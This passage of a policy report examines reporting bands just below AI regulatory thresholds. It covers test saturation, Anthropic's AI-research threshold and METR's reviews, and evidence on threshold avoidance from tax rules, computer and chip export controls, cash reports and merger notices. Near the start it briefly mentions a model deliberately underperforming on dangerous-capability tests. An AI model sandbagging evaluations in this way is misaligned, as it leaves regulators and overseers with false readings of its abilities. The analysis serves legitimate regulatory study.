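All these problems would disappear if regulators could measure dangerous abilities directly, and for a simple test the guard-band calculation works well. Suppose a law sets its threshold at a 50% pass rate on a test of 50 hacking tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 50% will sometimes pass a few more or fewer than 25 tasks by chance. The standard error, which serves as s, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.64 gives nearly 12 points, so the floor is about 38%, and a developer whose model passes 19 or more tasks would have to report.

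A longer test allows a narrower band. With 200 tasks the floor rises to about 44%, but halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and hard ones are expensive to write. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the developer has tried hard to get the model to pass them. If the developer deliberately holds back or the model deliberately underperforms, the error is no longer random.

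Drift also matters here. As described earlier, Google's results on the hardest cyber problems rose from 33% to 92% between August and November 2025. On a 50-task test with a reporting floor at 38%, the model at 33% would not have required a report and the next would have been far above the threshold, so no model would have been recorded inside the band. Google's alert thresholds, which also depend on judgement, at least gave the company some room to act earlier than a fixed score would have required.

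For the most capable models, a bigger obstacle is that many tests have become too easy. Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, so a gain in ability that raises one model's score from 50% to 72% would raise a better model's score only from 95% to 98%. With 50 tasks, the standard error at 95% is about 3 points, so nobody could tell the smaller increase from luck. Researchers call such a test saturated. Although it can still show that a model is good at the tasks, it can no longer rule out some greater ability, which is what developers have mostly used such tests to do.

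Saturation had already affected one widely used measure by early 2026. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval reached 60 hours because the model could do over 80% of the tasks. If a law had set its threshold at 48 hours, METR could not have ruled out that the model had crossed it, even though the best estimate was a quarter of the threshold.

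Other ways of measuring also have problems. METR ran trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In the early 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

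Companies can also survey their own staff. METR (2026) reviewed a survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In August, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its judgement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, saying that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

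A test score "just below" a threshold is therefore meaningful while the test is hard enough, but we can learn little about a capability from it once the score stops rising. A legislator could require developers to replace any test on which a model passes, say, 80% of the tasks, but models might saturate the new test before it is finished.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic reached a capability threshold in November 2026, and the case shows how awkward the idea of being just below a threshold can be. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet it. The first is that a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe or expect" two years of ordinary progress in a single year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of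 this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, describes two statements that Anthropic made a day apart. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it stated that the company had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company. But a reporting rule based only on models would have classed Anthropic as below the threshold on the day the company announced meeting it.

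Anthropic had a good reason to act on a forecast, because faster progress appears in test results only after the research behind it has been done. The company acknowledged in an earlier amendment that it had recognized a past acceleration only after it had happened. A band based on current readings would have the same delay unless developers also had to report their forecasts.

METR had meanwhile carried out its own study, with unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR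 would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined index of tests had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered this judgement very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

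If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the real uncertainty, a guard band for a threshold of 2 must start at about 1.5 to keep the risk of missing a true doubling to 5%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic model report had implied about 1.7, so a notice would have been due before METR finished its work. Allowing for the other assumptions would push the floor closer to 1, which means no acceleration. A band that wide would apply to almost any company whose research was speeding up.

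METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much information is lost when a company states only which side of a threshold it is on. The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97, and that Anthropic had written there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If Anthropic had been required to report its estimate and range, a regulator would have learned far more than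 it could from the public statement.

Outsiders still cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's determination depended on forecasts, and Zinner says the redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, but that concern would not rule out a confidential report to a regulator.

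A regulator could instead watch public test results for signs of acceleration. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when the rate had not changed. Public results also omit models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz points out that leaving out Anthropic's internal models made a sustained acceleration look like a one-off jump.

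METR's finding also affects the compute floor. Brinsa reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so Anthropic must be getting more from each operation than it used to. METR measured gains in ability, not compute savings, and the two may not grow at the same rate. But if efficiency were also improving twice as fast, a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed would become thirty-sixfold. The floor for a six-month band would drop from 3.1 × 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^25, and a floor fixed at 3 × 10^25 would be out of date in four months instead of eight.

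## Whether a band reduces gaming or moves it

A band reduces the jump in duties at the threshold, but it also gives developers a second figure to stay under. Developer B, for example, might cut a later run short to keep it below the band's floor of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The net effect depends on how burdensome the added duties are at each figure and how many developers want to train models near it. Economists have studied this kind of behaviour mainly in tax and labour law. American export controls have twice included something close to a reporting band.

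### How economists measure avoidance

Slemrod (2013) notes in *Buenas notches* that many kinds of tax policy create notches. Suppose a country taxes incomes up to 100,000 at 5% and taxes the whole of any larger income at 7.5%. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps only about 93,400. A person has to earn about 102,700 to keep as much as someone who earns 100,000, so nobody who could choose their income freely would pick a figure in between. Some people who would otherwise earn slightly more than 100,000 will work less or report less, so unusually many tax returns will show incomes just below the threshold.

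Economists call this excess bunching. To measure it, they count the taxpayers in each narrow slice of income, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the line, and extend the curve across the line to estimate what the counts would have been without the notch. The bunching is the surplus over the curve just below the line, and the gap just above shows where those people would have been.

The surplus alone understates how much people would like to avoid the line, because some do not notice it and others cannot adjust. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, correct for this by counting the people who stay in the range where earning more leaves them worse off, since they have evidently not adjusted. If the curve predicts 1,000 taxpayers in that range and 600 remain, only 40% have responded, so without obstacles the bunching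 would be about two and a half times as large.

Kleven and Waseem applied the method to income tax records from Pakistan. Bunching was large and sharp, yet most taxpayers in the ranges that left them worse off had not moved out of them. They concluded that notches are inefficient because notches cause large changes in behaviour even among people who would respond only modestly to an ordinary tax rate.

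A large developer faces a similar choice when it first approaches 10^26 FLOP. It can probably adjust more easily than Pakistani taxpayers, since it plans large runs months ahead and employs lawyers. But it cannot know its final compute exactly in advance, so a cautious developer would leave a margin. Bunching under a compute threshold would therefore probably be spread over a wide range, perhaps from 7 × 10^25 FLOP upwards, instead of concentrated at 9.9 × 10^25. Most of that range would lie inside the hypothetical band.

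### Splitting the jump in two

A simple hypothetical model shows what happens when a legislator moves part of the cost from the line to the floor. A developer that trains a model smaller than it wants, by an amount d, loses

k × d²

Squaring d means that a small cut costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot. If crossing a line costs J, a developer shrinks its run whenever k × d² is less than J. Everyone whose preferred size is within √(J/k) above the line therefore bunches below it. If preferred sizes are spread evenly, the width of that range also measures how many developers bunch. Adding up their losses gives the total waste from shrunken runs:

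waste = J^1.5 / (3√k)

If k is 1 and J is 10, a single line causes bunching over a range of √10, or 3.16, and the waste is 10.5. If the band's duties cost 2 and the remaining duties above the line cost 8, the ranges are 1.41 above the floor and 2.83 above the line. Their total is larger, at 4.24, but the waste falls about 19%, to 8.5. More developers cut their runs to avoid duties, but the average cut is smaller. Waste falls because most of it under the single line comes from the deepest cuts, which are as large as 3.16.

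| Cost of crossing the floor, then the line | Total range that bunches | Waste | Change in waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No band, then 10 | 3.16 | 10.5 | |
| 0.1, then 9.9 | 3.46 | 10.4 | −1% |
| 2, then 8 | 4.24 | 8.5 | −19% |
| 5, then 5 | 4.47 | 7.5 | −29% |
| 2, then 10 (no credit for work in the band) | 4.58 | 11.5 | +9% |

In the last row, a developer that crosses the line has to start again and cannot reuse its work from the band. Crossing the line therefore still costs 10, and the floor adds a further burden. The band then increases both the number of developers that bunch and the waste. A band can reduce waste only if developers can reuse their earlier tests, as they can in the hypothetical design.

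The model also assumes that developers are as common near the floor as near the line. Treating d as a proportional cut makes most sense, because losing 10^25 operations hurts a small run much more than a large one. The assumption then means that there are as many planned runs between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations as between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. In practice, small runs probably outnumber large ones. If developers are more than about 3.2 times as common around the floor as around the line, the band with costs of 2 and 8 creates more waste than the single line.

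With these numbers, the gap between the floor and the line must also be at least 1.41. If it is smaller, some developers that want to train just above the line will shrink their runs to below the floor and avoid both sets of duties.

A regulator may care less about the waste from shrunken runs than about the number of developers it cannot see. With a single line, every developer that bunches below it is hidden. With costs of 2 and 8, developers that stop just short of the line still file notices, and only those that shrink their runs to stay below the floor are hidden. The hidden range falls 55%, from 3.16 to 1.41. A notice costing 0.1 would cut it by 90%, to 0.32, but would hardly change how many developers stop short of the line. A very light band therefore reveals more avoidance than a heavier one but does less to reduce the waste.

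All of this assumes that developers stay under a threshold by training less. They could also train as much as they want and underreport it.

### Firms in Spain and France

Spanish firms with more than 6 million euros in reported revenue come under a Large Taxpayers Unit, which puts more effort into checking their transactions than ordinary tax offices do. The line is a useful comparison for a reporting band because a firm that stays under it gets less scrutiny. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) studied how firms responded. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, describes the data as financial statements from practically every Spanish firm. The statements come from a registry where firms must file accounts by law, and they record revenue, costs and number of employees (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2020, dataset description).

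Firms bunched below 6 million euros to avoid the closer checks, especially in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this as a sign that inspectors and records reinforce each other, because an inspector can find more when there are invoices to compare, so a firm with many invoices has more reason to avoid inspection.

This weakens the argument that few developers would change a training run to avoid a one-page notice. The notice takes little time to write, but it draws officials' attention to the developer. How much that matters depends on what the developer has to hide and what officials can do with the notice. A Spanish firm that under-reports its sales may owe back taxes once someone checks, whereas Developer A would owe nothing more after an honest notice if the statute let the state impose only the listed duties.

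Large training runs also leave traces in cloud bills and chip purchases. If a state could compare notices with cloud companies' records, as Egan and Heim's proposal would allow, it would catch more false counts. The Spanish evidence suggests that these checks would also give developers a stronger reason to stay under the floor. The two effects are hard to separate, because developers would do little to avoid a notice that nobody can check, but such a notice would also be of little use.

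In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including one that requires a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these laws from how firms cluster below that number. They built a model in which more productive managers run larger firms, fitted it to data on the population of French firms, and calculated what the economy would look like without the laws.

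In a 2013 draft, which used data from 2002 to 2007, the estimated loss was below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and above 5% if they could not fall. The published article revised these figures. In the draft, workers lost most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. So the firms that bunch do not bear most of the cost of a threshold. The two-step model counts only the losses of the firms that bunch and leaves out the effects on employees, customers and larger competitors.

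The French 50-employee line resembles the revenue line in the American state laws more than the compute line. A developer with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue of 490 million dollars, just under the revenue line, has a reason to delay some sales until the next calendar year, and a band below the compute line would not change that. The incentive is probably weak for a company whose revenue doubles every year, since it would cross the line soon anyway, whereas a French firm may stay near 50 employees for decades.

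The same behaviour occurs outside tax and labour law, as when bank customers split cash deposits or factories limit their emissions to stay under a regulatory threshold. But the closest precedents for a compute band come from export controls, because their thresholds are also based on computing power.

### The notice band for computers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers because they could help other countries design weapons. The rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that exporters needed a licence above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the rules divided the world into four tiers. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters to those countries needed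 a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. Exporters decided for themselves whether the buyer of a computer between those speeds was civilian.

The system failed quickly. In 1997 American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Congress responded with what was in effect a reporting band. From February 1998, anyone selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country had to notify the Commerce Department first.

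The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) sets out the procedure. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, passed each notice to the defence, energy and state departments and to an arms control agency within 24 hours. If none objected within ten days, the exporter could ship the computer. An objection turned the notice into a licence application. The bureau estimated that a notice would take 52.5 minutes to complete and a follow-up report after shipment another 15. One of the provision's authors later told the U.S. House of Representatives that it was meant to give the government a chance to review sales and had not stopped them.

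GAO counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the sales (88%) go ahead and sent back 9 incomplete notices. They required a licence for the other 101, mostly because they suspected the buyer had links to the military or to weapons programmes. The Commerce Department approved 16 of those licence applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales.

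GAO found that in some of the returned cases, the exporter then withdrew its application and sold the buyer a computer below the 2,000 MTOPS floor, which needed no permission. GAO does not give the number of such cases. Its records would not include exporters who had offered a slower machine from the start.

Still, the notice does not seem to have driven most sales below the floor. The *Commerce Report* (1999), from the same bureau under its later name, the Bureau of Industry and Security, counted 390 computers above 2,000 MTOPS sold to these countries in the first year, up from 279 in the previous calendar year. This is only weak evidence that exporters did not mind the notice, because computers were getting faster and more of them passed 2,000 MTOPS each year. William Reinsch, the official in charge, said technology had already overtaken the figure.

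Buyers could also avoid both thresholds by linking several slower computers together, so that no single machine needed a notice or a licence. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were doing this. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2001 GAO, a Washington research centre and a Pentagon advisory board had all called for dropping MTOPS as a measure, partly because it worked badly for linked machines.

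The government kept raising both figures, as this table of its announcements shows.

| Announced | Floor for notices (MTOPS) | Licence line for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Original band, in force February 1998 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

According to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), the government made the first increase because computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were so widely available that it considered them uncontrollable. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine might have needed a licence under the original rules.

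The President could raise the licence line at once, but could raise the floor only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months, later shortened to 60 days. The width of the band therefore depended partly on this delay. For about five weeks in early 2001, the band ran from 12,500 to 85,000 MTOPS, almost a factor of seven. On 20 March the floor rose to the licence line and the notices stopped, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) records. The law remained in force, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

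The notices lasted about three years, and rising computer speeds did more to end them than avoidance did. Delays in raising the floor in 2000 and 2001 forced exporters to report ordinary machines. The floor of a compute band for AI would need to fall over time, so delays would instead let capable models go unreported.

### Chips built to fit under the rules

The second band concerned AI chips, and in this case Nvidia did design products to fit under the thresholds. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, and reduced the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Institute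 for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. The new rule dropped connection speed and used two other measures. Total processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. According to the National Law Review, the bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a few restricted ones. Linked computers had caused the same problem in the 1990s.

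The rule set a middle range below the main performance threshold of 4,800. According to Export Compliance Daily, this range covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips with a density of 5.92 or more fell under the stricter controls instead.

An exporter of data-centre chips in the middle range could send a notice instead of applying for a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that exporters could also use the notice for some faster chips not made for data centres, such as those in gaming computers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter had to state the chip's performance and density and supply a data sheet showing how the chip was marketed. The government then had 25 days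 to say whether the exporter needed a licence.

This was a much heavier step than the 1998 notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for licences to China, so an exporter whose notice failed would probably lose the sale. In the two-step model, the floor accounted for a large share of the total cost.

Nvidia announced the H20 a few weeks later. The chip's performance is usually given as about 2,368, just over 1% below the floor of 2,400. Because that is more than 1,600, Nvidia also had to keep the chip's density below 3.2. The H20 therefore needed neither a notice nor a licence under these limits.

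The band did not stop Nvidia from designing chips to fit under the rules, but it changed which chips Nvidia could sell. The H20 had far less processing performance than the H800 and was not particularly fast at training models. But it had fast memory, which the rule did not measure, and the Institute for Progress estimated that it was 20% faster than the banned H100 at running finished models. That speed became more valuable with the rise of reasoning models. By early 2025, Chinese companies had ordered over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than 16 billion dollars.

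The government required a licence for the H20 in the spring of 2025, then approved sales that summer in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress had suggested adding memory bandwidth to the control measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in January 2026, but in a rule that loosened the controls. The bureau said it would now consider licences case by case for chips with performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how this opened the way for Nvidia's H200. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* noted that the H200 was a full chip rather than a reduced version like the H20, and that the government might limit how many each Chinese company could buy.

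The two export bands suggest that gaming depends more on what an exporter stands to lose by crossing the floor than on whether a floor exists. In 1998 an exporter spent an hour on paperwork, waited ten days and usually got its sale, and most sellers seem to have accepted that. In 2023 an exporter risked losing the Chinese market for a product, and Nvidia designed a chip to fit under the floor. Two cases cannot prove the link, especially as nobody knows how many exporters chose slower computers in 1998 to stay under the floor.

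AI developers would also probably do less gaming than the chip case suggests. Nvidia could sell one design a million times, which justified a lot of engineering to get the specification right, and it knew the chip's performance before selling any. A developer that keeps a model below 10^26 operations saves the cost of compliance for that one model, and it doesn't know the final compute count until training ends.

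### Bunching by AI developers

The available figures cannot show whether AI developers already bunch just below the compute thresholds. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to tell a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. California's law also took effect only in January 2026, so developers may have planned many of this year's models before then.

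Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations is not evidence of bunching. Bunching would mean a cluster of models close to the threshold, and without totals for individual models, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether such a cluster exists.

Anthropic would probably also gain less from staying under the line than a newcomer would. If it has already trained a model above 10^26, as Nesov believes, each further model above the line adds relatively few duties. Developer A has never crossed the line, so its first model to do so would bring all the duties at once. Bunching is therefore most likely among companies about to cross for the first time, which are the companies a state knows least about.

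A developer that wants to stay under a compute line can train a smaller model, choose a counting method that gives a lower total, or improve the model in ways that add little to the total. A band reduces the reward for training a model just too small to cross the line, and it gives the state a compute count to question when a developer has counted selectively. But it doesn't address improvements that a compute count misses, just as a lower performance limit didn't address the H20's memory. A band based on test scores would avoid that problem, but developers could then game the scores.

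A band would at least let a state look for bunching. Suppose the state received 20 notices a year for runs between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and that without avoidance the runs would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. It should expect fewer than two above 9 × 10^25. Five or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so officials would have good reason to ask those developers how they had counted compute and whether they had changed their plans. The state would need more notices to be sure of the broader hump that cautious developers would produce.

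Avoidance at the floor would be harder to detect, because developers below it file nothing. The only sign in the notices would be a gap just above the floor. Of the same 20 notices, the state should expect two or three between 3 and 3.5 × 10^25, but about 6% of the time it would receive none in that range even if nobody was avoiding the floor. To learn how many developers had stopped at 2.9 × 10^25, the state would need another source, such as the totals that cloud companies could keep for each customer.

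## Whether near-threshold reports tell regulators anything useful

A report from a developer in the band, however short, is worth collecting only if it could change what a regulator does. Two American reporting systems differ greatly in this respect. Investigators never open most of the cash reports that banks send to the Treasury, but antitrust agencies almost stopped investigating small mergers once companies no longer had to report them.

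### Decisions a band report could change

The state learns from the notice before training who may soon cross the threshold. That could change whether the office prepares for a particular model.

A hypothetical office knows of ten large developers and expects one of them to cross 10^26 FLOP this year, but cannot tell which. Preparing for a developer costs $1 million and saves $5 million if that developer crosses. Each has a one in ten chance of crossing, so preparing for one saves $500,000 on average, less than it costs, and the office prepares for none. If four of the ten file notices and the developer that crosses will be one of those four, the chance for each of them rises to one in four, and preparing for one saves $1.25 million on average. The office then prepares for all four and comes out $1 million ahead, or $250,000 per notice.

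If only 15% of developers in the band went on to cross the threshold, preparing would save $750,000 on average, less than it costs, so the office would again do nothing. At these costs, the notices are useful as a warning only if more than one in five of the developers that file go on to cross.

The summary of safety tests could change where regulators set the threshold. Suppose California received 20 careful summaries in a year and none showed a dangerous ability. A substantial share of such models could still be dangerous. Even if 14% were, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 20 was. But a single well-documented dangerous model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP would be a strong reason to lower the threshold. Band reports are therefore better at showing that a threshold is too high than that it is low enough.

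Regulators in other fields seem to have seldom changed a threshold because of reports from just below it. The closest case is the EPA's decision to lower its action level for lead in drinking water. The agency had the data to do this because utilities had been sampling their water whether or not lead exceeded that level.

Reports also show what ordinary development looks like, which helps officials decide whom to question. A developer that ends a training run a third short of its plan may have lost access to chips, or may be trying to stay below the threshold. An official who has seen a dozen ordinary runs has some idea how often plans change by that much. Similarly, if most developers near the threshold spend weeks trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and one spends an afternoon, officials know to ask about that developer's test summary.

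### Cash reports and the $10,000 line

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never raised it. Many criminals avoid these reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even when the money was obtained legally.

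Banks also have duties below the reporting threshold. When a customer spends between $3,000 and $10,000 in cash on a money order, cashier's cheque or traveller's cheque, the bank must check the customer's identity and keep a record, which it gives to the Treasury only on request. This range is a true band, though it requires records instead of reports, like OSHA's action level for lead in workplace air.

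Suspicious activity reports depend on a judgement as well as an amount. A bank must file one for a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects, among other things, that the customer designed the transaction to avoid a cash report.

From 7 March 2026, the Treasury required certain money-transfer businesses along the border with Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money Laundering Better*. This reporting band is directly below the national threshold, but it covers only places and businesses that the Treasury considers risky, and such orders lapse unless the Treasury renews them.

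In the 2024 fiscal year, financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

Investigators open few of the cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examined 167 million of them, filed over ten years, and found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal. Several agencies also download the reports into their own systems. When GAO included those systems, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. Criminal investigators at the tax authority traced about 35 cases a year to cash reports, or very roughly one for every half a million filed. Few other agencies keep such a count, so the total is higher.

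The 95% of reports that go unopened can still be useful. Investigators search the database for a suspect's name and open whatever comes up, and nobody can know in advance which names they will need. Some also read the summary on the search screen, which does not count as opening a report, although downloading thousands at once does. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 91% considered cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. However, 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

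Most reports are close to the threshold. Raising it to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the filings in 2023. Agencies opened reports for smaller amounts slightly less often that year, about 2.2% of those for less than $50,000 compared with 3.4% of those for more. Even so, an estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

Criminals who split up cash deposits to avoid a cash report can still be investigated, because bank staff see the smaller deposits and can report them as suspicious. Banks recorded more than 900,000 instances of this practice, known as structuring, a year in their suspicious activity reports between 2019 and 2023, and agencies opened such reports more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022. A developer that stayed below the bottom of an AI reporting band would leave no such trace unless cloud companies counted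 its compute.

Honest customers also make deposits near $10,000, and for years banks reported many of them as a precaution. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators explained in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* that a transaction at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a senior Treasury official called the time banks spent on such reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

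An AI regulator should treat a compute count the same way. A run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP is a reason to read the notice carefully, but not evidence of avoidance. The state would need something more, such as a sudden change of plan or an unusual way of counting. A ban on structuring would be hard to apply because a developer can nearly always give a technical reason for the size of a run.

The $10,000 threshold does not appear to have changed in 2026. In July, members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it, and she replied that Treasury officials might take steps to do so (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). If the Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports. FinCEN has long been able to see which reports investigators open, but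 GAO found that it did not use this information to evaluate its own requirements. The Treasury has therefore learned little from half a century of near-threshold reports about where to set its threshold.

### When fear of fines buries the useful reports

Suspicious activity reports can also lose their value because banks decide which transactions to report and have reason to report too many. Takáts (2011) models this problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. In the model, a bank examines each transaction and gets a signal, sometimes wrong, that it is suspicious or innocent. The bank can file a report or stay silent, but it cannot convey how suspicious the transaction looks. The government then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers money laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

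Even when a transaction looks innocent, the bank will report it if

b × I × F > c

Here b is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is money laundering, I is the chance that the government uncovers it without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. The inequality is rearranged from a result in Takáts's 2006 working paper.

The bank's behaviour can change sharply as the fine rises. Suppose 2% of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, which makes b about 0.23%. If the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering and a report costs $50 to file, the bank's reporting changes at a fine of about $442,000. Below that, the bank reports only the transactions that seem suspicious, provided the fine is still large enough to make it look at its transactions at all. About 12% of transactions seem suspicious, and roughly one report in six concerns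 real laundering. Above $442,000, the bank reports every transaction, and only one report in fifty concerns real laundering.

At that point the reports add no information, because the government already knew that one transaction in fifty was criminal. In the model, prosecutions rise as fines increase, then fall back to their level without reports. Society is then worse off than with no reporting, because it bears the cost of writing the reports. Takáts recommends lower fines and a small fee for each report, to give banks a reason not to file weak ones.

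The American figures are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew rapidly after 1996, while federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. But the number of prosecutions also depends on other things, such as how many investigators work on these cases. Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks before and after official inspections and finds that inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. More pressure on banks can therefore produce more good reports, at least up to a point.

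American policy has begun to move in the direction Takáts recommended. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed taking major enforcement action over how banks run their programmes only when failures are systemic or serious, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

A compute band largely avoids over-reporting because developers must file based on a fixed amount of compute. Developer A does not have to judge whether its run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is suspicious, so a large fine for not reporting would not lead it to send extra notices. Over-reporting is a greater risk with incident reports, where a developer has to decide what counts as critical and may face a large fine for leaving something out.

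A developer afraid of leaving something out of its summary of safety tests could attach 300 pages of minor results and bury the one that matters. But a summary, unlike a report in the model, can state how serious each result is. A page limit would help, as would a rule that the state may fine a developer for a false or missing summary but not for omitting a trivial result.

### What happened when merger notices stopped

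The American merger rules provide a cleaner test of how useful reports are, because Congress removed the reporting duty for smaller mergers but left the underlying prohibition in place. Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies to notify the federal antitrust agencies before a large merger and then wait 10 to 30 days. Before the Act, companies had merged in secret and combined their operations so thoroughly that a court could hardly separate them. In February 2001 the minimum size for reporting rose from $10–15 million to $50 million. A $30 million merger was still illegal if it harmed competition, but the companies no longer had to report it.

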